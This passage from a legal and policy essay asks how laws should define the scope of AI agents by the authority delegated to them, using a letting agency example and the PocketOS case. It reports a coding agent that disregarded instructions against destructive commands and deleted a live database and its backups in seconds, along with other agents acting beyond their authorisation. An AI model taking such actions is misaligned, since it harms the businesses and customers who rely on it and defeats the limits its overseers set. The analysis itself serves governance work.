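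| **Tools** | Email, a calendar, a credit-check service | The software that connects the model to its tools |
| **Credentials** | A digital key to the applicants' files | The records system, which checks the key at each request |
| **Spending limits** | £30 for one credit check, £300 in a day | The payment system, if someone has set the limit there |
| **Approval steps** | A manager approves each offer of a tenancy | The software that makes the agent wait, and the manager's attention |
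| **Onward delegation** | The agent asks a second agent to read payslips | The limits on the key that the first agent passes on |

Instructions are the weakest of these limits because they work only if the model follows them. A credential works however the model behaves, because the records system refuses any request the credential doesn't cover. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, compare this to letting a calendar application read a user's calendar. They want outside services to be able to verify that a client is an AI agent, which human it acts for and what that human has permitted it to do.

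Delegation from one agent to another needs a further rule, or the second agent could end up with more power than the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent permissions, describes a cryptographic method that prevents an agent from widening a permission when it passes it on. If the letting agency's agent has a key to 200 applicants' files, it can give the payslip reader a key to one file, and the reader cannot turn that into a key to the rest. But a model may be choosing which permissions to pass on, and the method would not stop it from passing on access to all 200 files.

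Spending limits can fail when agents share a budget. Suppose £300 remains for the day and two agents each try to spend £200. If both check the balance before either pays, each finds enough money, and together they spend £400. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money before issuing a credential that works only once. After the first agent reserves its £200, only £100 remains for the second. The protocol checks agents and human staff against the same record of delegated powers, so applying the limit does not require a definition of AI.

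### A tenant who never gets a reply

Authority to decide is the power to settle a question about someone, such as whether they get a flat. Authority to act is the power to change things directly, for example by paying, deleting or sending. The systems in the right-hand column of the housing benefit grid had both, because they decided claims and stopped payments. Many agents have a lot of one kind of authority and little of the other.

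The letting agency's agent has authority to decide most enquiries. The agency advertises a flat and receives 200 enquiries. The agent invites 15 people to a viewing and never answers the other 185, so the agency's files contain no refusals. A manager meets the 15 and chooses one.

Under the majority's test in the Australian tax case, this silence would not be a decision, because it involved neither a human mental process nor an outward act. Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful to the 185 applicants. The EU's Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, and no person looked at these enquiries. It is unclear, though, whether the silence affected an applicant significantly enough. One unanswered email about one flat might not be enough, but an applicant would have a much better case if the agency managed a third of the flats in a small town and its AI agent ignored her every time.

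Colorado's Act probably covers the agent too. It applies to actions as well as decisions about access to housing, and the agent limited the manager's choice to 15 applicants. The exclusion for conversational tools should not apply, because the agency configured this tool to select tenants. Under California's rules, the agent replaced a human decision-maker for the 185 applicants it screened out, but a small letting agency may fall below the state's size thresholds.

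Colorado gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain it, but an unanswered email has no obvious date of refusal. After ten days, the applicant cannot tell whether the agent has rejected her or has not yet reached her enquiry. A legislature could solve this by treating an enquiry as refused if it gets no answer within a set period, such as 14 days.

The agent meets the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, but whether it is high-risk depends on why it ignored people. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it produces credit scores that determine access to housing, and describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. An agent that ignores applicants who seem unable to afford the rent is therefore probably high-risk, while one that ignores people who own dogs or want to move in late probably isn't, even though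 the applicant gets no reply in either case. The Annex III list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and its entry on benefits and social housing applies only to systems used by public authorities or on their behalf.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to the AI Incident Database report *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, without stopping to ask for help.

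That volume held the live database and its backups, so a single request deleted both. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Much of the story comes from the company's founder, who blamed the providers' systems as well as the agent.

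Article 22 of the GDPR would not help a driver whose PocketOS booking disappeared, even if she lost a car for the weekend, because the agent had not assessed her or ruled on any application. The GDPR does require companies to keep personal data secure, and that duty applies whether an agent or an engineer deletes the records. Neither Colorado's Act nor Canada's directive would cover the deletion, because it was not a decision about a client or consumer. The American memorandum M-25-21 refers to a "decision or action", which could include a deletion, but only by a federal agency and only if it significantly affected matters such as safety or civil rights.

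The EU AI Act comes closer. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover agents, which are not a separate category. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The text gives some basis for this worry, since Article 3(1) mentions predictions, content, recommendations and decisions but not actions. But the words "such as" leave that list open, and the outputs need only be able to influence a "virtual" environment, as a command that deletes a database plainly does.

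A system that meets the definition is subject to few duties unless it is high-risk, and a coding agent is hard to fit into the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The nearest entry covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, such as large cloud services. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this entry to components that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and are used by organisations that a member state has identified as critical. Under this reading, a system that controls the fire alarms in such a cloud provider's data centre is high-risk, but an agent able to erase every customer's data there is not.

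A coding agent could also become high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A general office agent could then be high-risk because a customer might use it to rank job applicants. This rule would still fit the danger at PocketOS poorly, because an agent sold only for programming could avoid the high-risk duties while keeping its ability to delete data.

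| | Agent that ignores applicants | Agent that deletes a database |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 22** | Covered if the effect on the applicant is significant enough | Not covered |
| **Colorado's Act** | Probably covered | Not covered |
| **EU AI Act: definition of an AI system** | Covered | Covered |
| **EU AI Act: high-risk** | Probably, if it judges ability to pay | Probably not, if sold only for programming |

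The Act can also regulate the model inside the agent. The Commission says it can treat a model's autonomy and use of tools as decisive when deciding whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk. But the resulting duties fall on the model's developer. A company like PocketOS would still have no high-risk duties when deciding what its coding agent could delete.

### Older laws on trading and driving

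Legislators had already regulated authority to act in other fields. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, covers algorithmic trading, in which an algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order and its timing, price and quantity, according to *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

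Suppose a fund manager tells a program to buy 10,000 shares by four o'clock, and the program splits the purchase into 100 orders and times each one. This is algorithmic trading even though a human chose the share and the total, because the program determined the size and timing of individual orders. It would not be algorithmic trading if the program had only flagged the share as cheap and she had placed the order herself, provided that no algorithm then carried out the trade. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) makes this distinction.

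The law also covers trading in which human involvement is only nominal. The version of the EU's supplementary rules that Britain kept, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as absent or limited if a system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. ESMA published a supervisory briefing on 26 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing, as reposted by RegAlert, treats trading as algorithmic even if a human intervenes, unless the algorithm only routes the order or processes it after the trade.

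None of this depends on technique, so a hand-written rule that sells when a price drops by 5 per cent is covered in the same way as a neural network. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that AI-based trading is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the Act adds little for such software.

A similar rule for coding agents might cover any software that determines part of a command to a live system. It would have covered the agent at PocketOS but not a tool that suggests commands for an engineer to type. This rule would be harder to write than the one for trading, because trading orders have a standard form and pass through venues that record them. An agent's actions range from moving a meeting to wiping a disk, so the legislature would have to specify which actions the rule covers.

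Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel this way and must be able to do so safely and legally. The test is specific to the location and circumstances of the journey, so a car might pass on a motorway and fail in a village. The section containing the test did not come into force when the Act became law.

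Testing by location would suit coding agents well. A company can reasonably let an agent do almost anything in a staging environment and very little in the live system, and a scope rule could treat the two separately. The monitoring test would work badly for these agents. An engineer who was watching PocketOS's agent and intended to intervene might not have had time, because a single request was enough to delete everything. A better test for software would be whether a person has to approve an action beforehand or can reverse it afterwards.

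### Grading agents

Instead of a single boundary, a law could sort agents into grades and increase the duties with each one. The best-known scale comes from Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who base it on the role left to the user. The examples below apply it to the letting agency:

| Level | User's role | At the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | The manager tells the agent which emails to send |
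| **2** | Collaborator | The manager and the agent share the work, and she can take over at any point |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent runs the letting and asks what kind of tenant the landlord prefers |
| **4** | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step, such as an offer |
| **5** | Observer | The manager can read the log and switch the agent off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulators and industry can use such scales.

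A statute that used these level numbers would need to define them carefully. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, sets Feng and colleagues' levels beside others that use nearly the same words. On one of those scales, the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. A law that specified only "Level 3 or above" would cover different agents depending on which scale a court used.

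Such scales also give a rough picture of how much autonomy people grant in practice. In 2025, Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, at Level 2, and the coding agents Devin and SWE Agent at Level 4. Their examples of Level 5 were research systems, including The AI Scientist. *Defining AI Agents* reported in September 2026 that most agents were still not fully autonomous. These classifications describe products and do not measure what users allow. At Level 4, the user can set when the agent must ask for approval, so one customer may require it for every payment while another requires it only for payments of £5,000 or more.

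Feng and colleagues also identify a weakness at Level 4, where users may stop paying attention and approve everything. An agent that asks for approval 80 times a day may be at Level 4 on paper but close to Level 5 in practice. As with the overloaded benefits officer, a law that used the scale would depend on proving what a reviewer really does, which is difficult.

The level of autonomy also doesn't show how much harm an agent could do. An agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised is at Level 5, while one that helps an engineer change a bank's payment system may be at Level 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, address this by profiling each agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, roughly how far an agent can affect its surroundings, is the closest to authority to act. The payment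 system agent would score low on autonomy and high on efficacy, the reverse of the photograph sorter.

A profile describes an agent better than a single number, but it is harder to turn into a scope rule. Four dimensions with only three grades each give 81 possible profiles, and a legislature would have to say which of them trigger duties. A simpler rule could start from permissions. It would cover any agent that can move money, delete records or change other people's access, and impose heavier duties if no person approves those actions. An inspector could check much of this by reading the settings of the systems the agent uses.

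### Official work in 2026

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for AI agents, or "agentic AI", on 22 January 2026. The government called it the first in the world to offer companies a comprehensive guide to deploying such agents responsibly (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility.

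The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use someone else's. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Singapore could therefore leave the framework's scope loosely defined. The authority updated the framework on 20 May with case studies on systems of several agents, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

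In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the credentials themselves. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would link each agent to a specific user, control what it may do, and record its actions. NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

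Booth and colleagues include "software and AI agents" and define both by their ability to decide and act with limited supervision. They exclude systems that consist only of a language model and its training data, and systems that only look up documents to improve an answer. Their scope is therefore close to one based on authority to act. They also exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first, because a company has less control over them.

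The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a later post based on those comments, NIST said many of the weaknesses in current practice are the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. The work is still at an early stage. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, includes a summary of the comments and an invitation to submit more. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper used "AI", but a standard that applies to whatever holds a credential can still apply after such a change of name.

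European regulators have mostly explained how existing law applies. The European Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has issued a tender that includes evaluating their safety and security. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agentic AI and data protection. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* places the note in a growing body of commentary by regulators, including Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Spanish data protection authority. These regulators can use data protection law to address the letting agency's agent, which handles applicants' personal details, but that law is less useful when an agent wipes a company's product designs.

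### Agents that exceed their authority

The main objection to defining scope by delegated authority is that an agent may do more than anyone authorised. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands, but the agent deleted the company's database. If a law had covered only agents with permission to delete live data, PocketOS could have said in good faith before the deletion that the law did not cover its agent.

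*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes another case besides PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, and a count cannot show how often incidents happen without the number of agents in use.

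Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceed their authority. In the common law of agency, one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) may act on her behalf and under her control. If the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, she may be bound by what he does even if he has none. Suppose the letting agency's software offers Flat 12 for £900 a month, against its instructions. An applicant who accepts could argue by the same reasoning that the agency must honour the offer, because it put the software in charge of its correspondence.

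In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent may know things its principal does not, have too much discretion, or fail to serve the principal's interests. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. A firm can pay human agents by results, monitor them, or sue them, but monitoring and enforcement may not be effective against software that works faster and on a larger scale than any person.

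The comparison has other limits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent consents to the principal's control and software does not. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends using agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet rather than applying it directly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, adds that the literature relies heavily on the common law and neglects other legal systems. Agency law also mainly helps people who deal with the agent, and the drivers who lost their bookings had no dealings with PocketOS's coding agent.

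Supporters of authority-based definitions can reply that scope should depend on the access a system could use, regardless of its instructions. The deletion at PocketOS succeeded, so the request must have had enough access to delete the volume. This version of the test would have covered the company's agent from the start.

Suppose a company runs 40 agents. It has authorised 5 of them to delete live data, but another 15 run on machines where a key stored in a file would let them do the same. A rule based on granted authority covers 5 agents, and one based on usable access covers 20. The company can take the extra 15 out of scope by moving the key, which also removes most of the danger. That makes it a better way to avoid regulation than replacing a neural network with a regression or hiring someone to click "approve".

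A broad version of the test would cover a great many household agents, because a personal assistant that runs on its owner's laptop may be able to reach her bank account through a saved password. A legislature could limit the test to organisations, or to access that affects many people. It is also hard to say what a highly capable agent "could" reach, because some models can find and exploit unknown software flaws. If usable access included every system an agent might break into, the rule would depend on the model's skill, and regulators would again have to test capabilities. A workable rule would count only the access an agent can get without bypassing security, and leave break-ins to the laws on frontier models.

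### Changing authority and small actions

An agent's authority can also change while it works. The letting agency's agent might start the morning with access to email, connect to the repairs ledger to answer a question about a boiler, and be able to pay plumbers by the afternoon. A classification made when the agency bought the software would then be out of date. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, and whether the rules can be updated as the agent's context changes.

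AI agents can also create a risk by combining information. The viewing calendar shows when a tenant will be out, the repairs ledger shows that her back door does not lock, and a member of staff may be entitled to see either one. An agent that puts the two together in an answer tells that person when the flat will be empty and how to get in, even though no single permission was too broad.

One solution is to classify an agent by the greatest authority it can acquire without a person's approval. An agent that can connect itself to the payment system would then count as able to make payments, even while it only answers emails. If a manager has to approve the connection, the agent would move into the higher class when she approves it. This gives a company a reason to require approval when an agent gains authority, as well as when it makes a payment.

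Withdrawing authority is complicated too, because agents share helpers. Suppose the agency's lettings agent and repairs agent both use the same document reader, and the agency cuts off the lettings agent after a mistake. VERA, one of the systems covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent chain of authority to it remains valid, so the repairs agent could keep using the document reader. To find out what the document reader was allowed to do, an inspector would have to trace every chain.

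Many small actions can add up to a large effect even when an agent's authority stays the same. If an agent may refund up to £50 without approval, and a fault makes it refund £50 each to 4,000 people who were owed nothing, every refund is within its authority but the total is £200,000. A scope rule that exempted agents with limits of £50 or less would miss this agent. The rule should cover the total an agent can spend before somebody checks, much as a contract can limit both single payments and daily spending.

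Actions of different kinds are harder to add up. The agent may have good reasons to read applicants' bank statements and to email outsiders, but it should not email those statements to outsiders. Bounded Agents, another system in the survey, keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Someone has to anticipate each combination, and a check on a single session could miss one split between two agents.

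The European Commission's rule against splitting a high-risk product into exempt pieces solves part of this problem, because it also covers agents that work through linked actions. If one agent reads enquiries, a second estimates income and a third decides whom to answer, the letting agency cannot treat each as a minor tool. But linking the coding agent to other agents does not by itself make it high-risk, because their joint purpose must still be on the list.

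The rule also considers the parts of one configuration together, but not the choices of separate firms. Suppose 30 letting agencies in a city, each controlling about 3 per cent of the flats, buy the same AI agent, and every copy ignores applicants whose income comes from housing benefit. Each agency can truthfully say that one unanswered email did little harm, but an applicant on housing benefit cannot get a viewing for about 90 per cent of the city's flats. A regulator could not discover this from any one agency's permission settings and would have to compare the logs of all 30.
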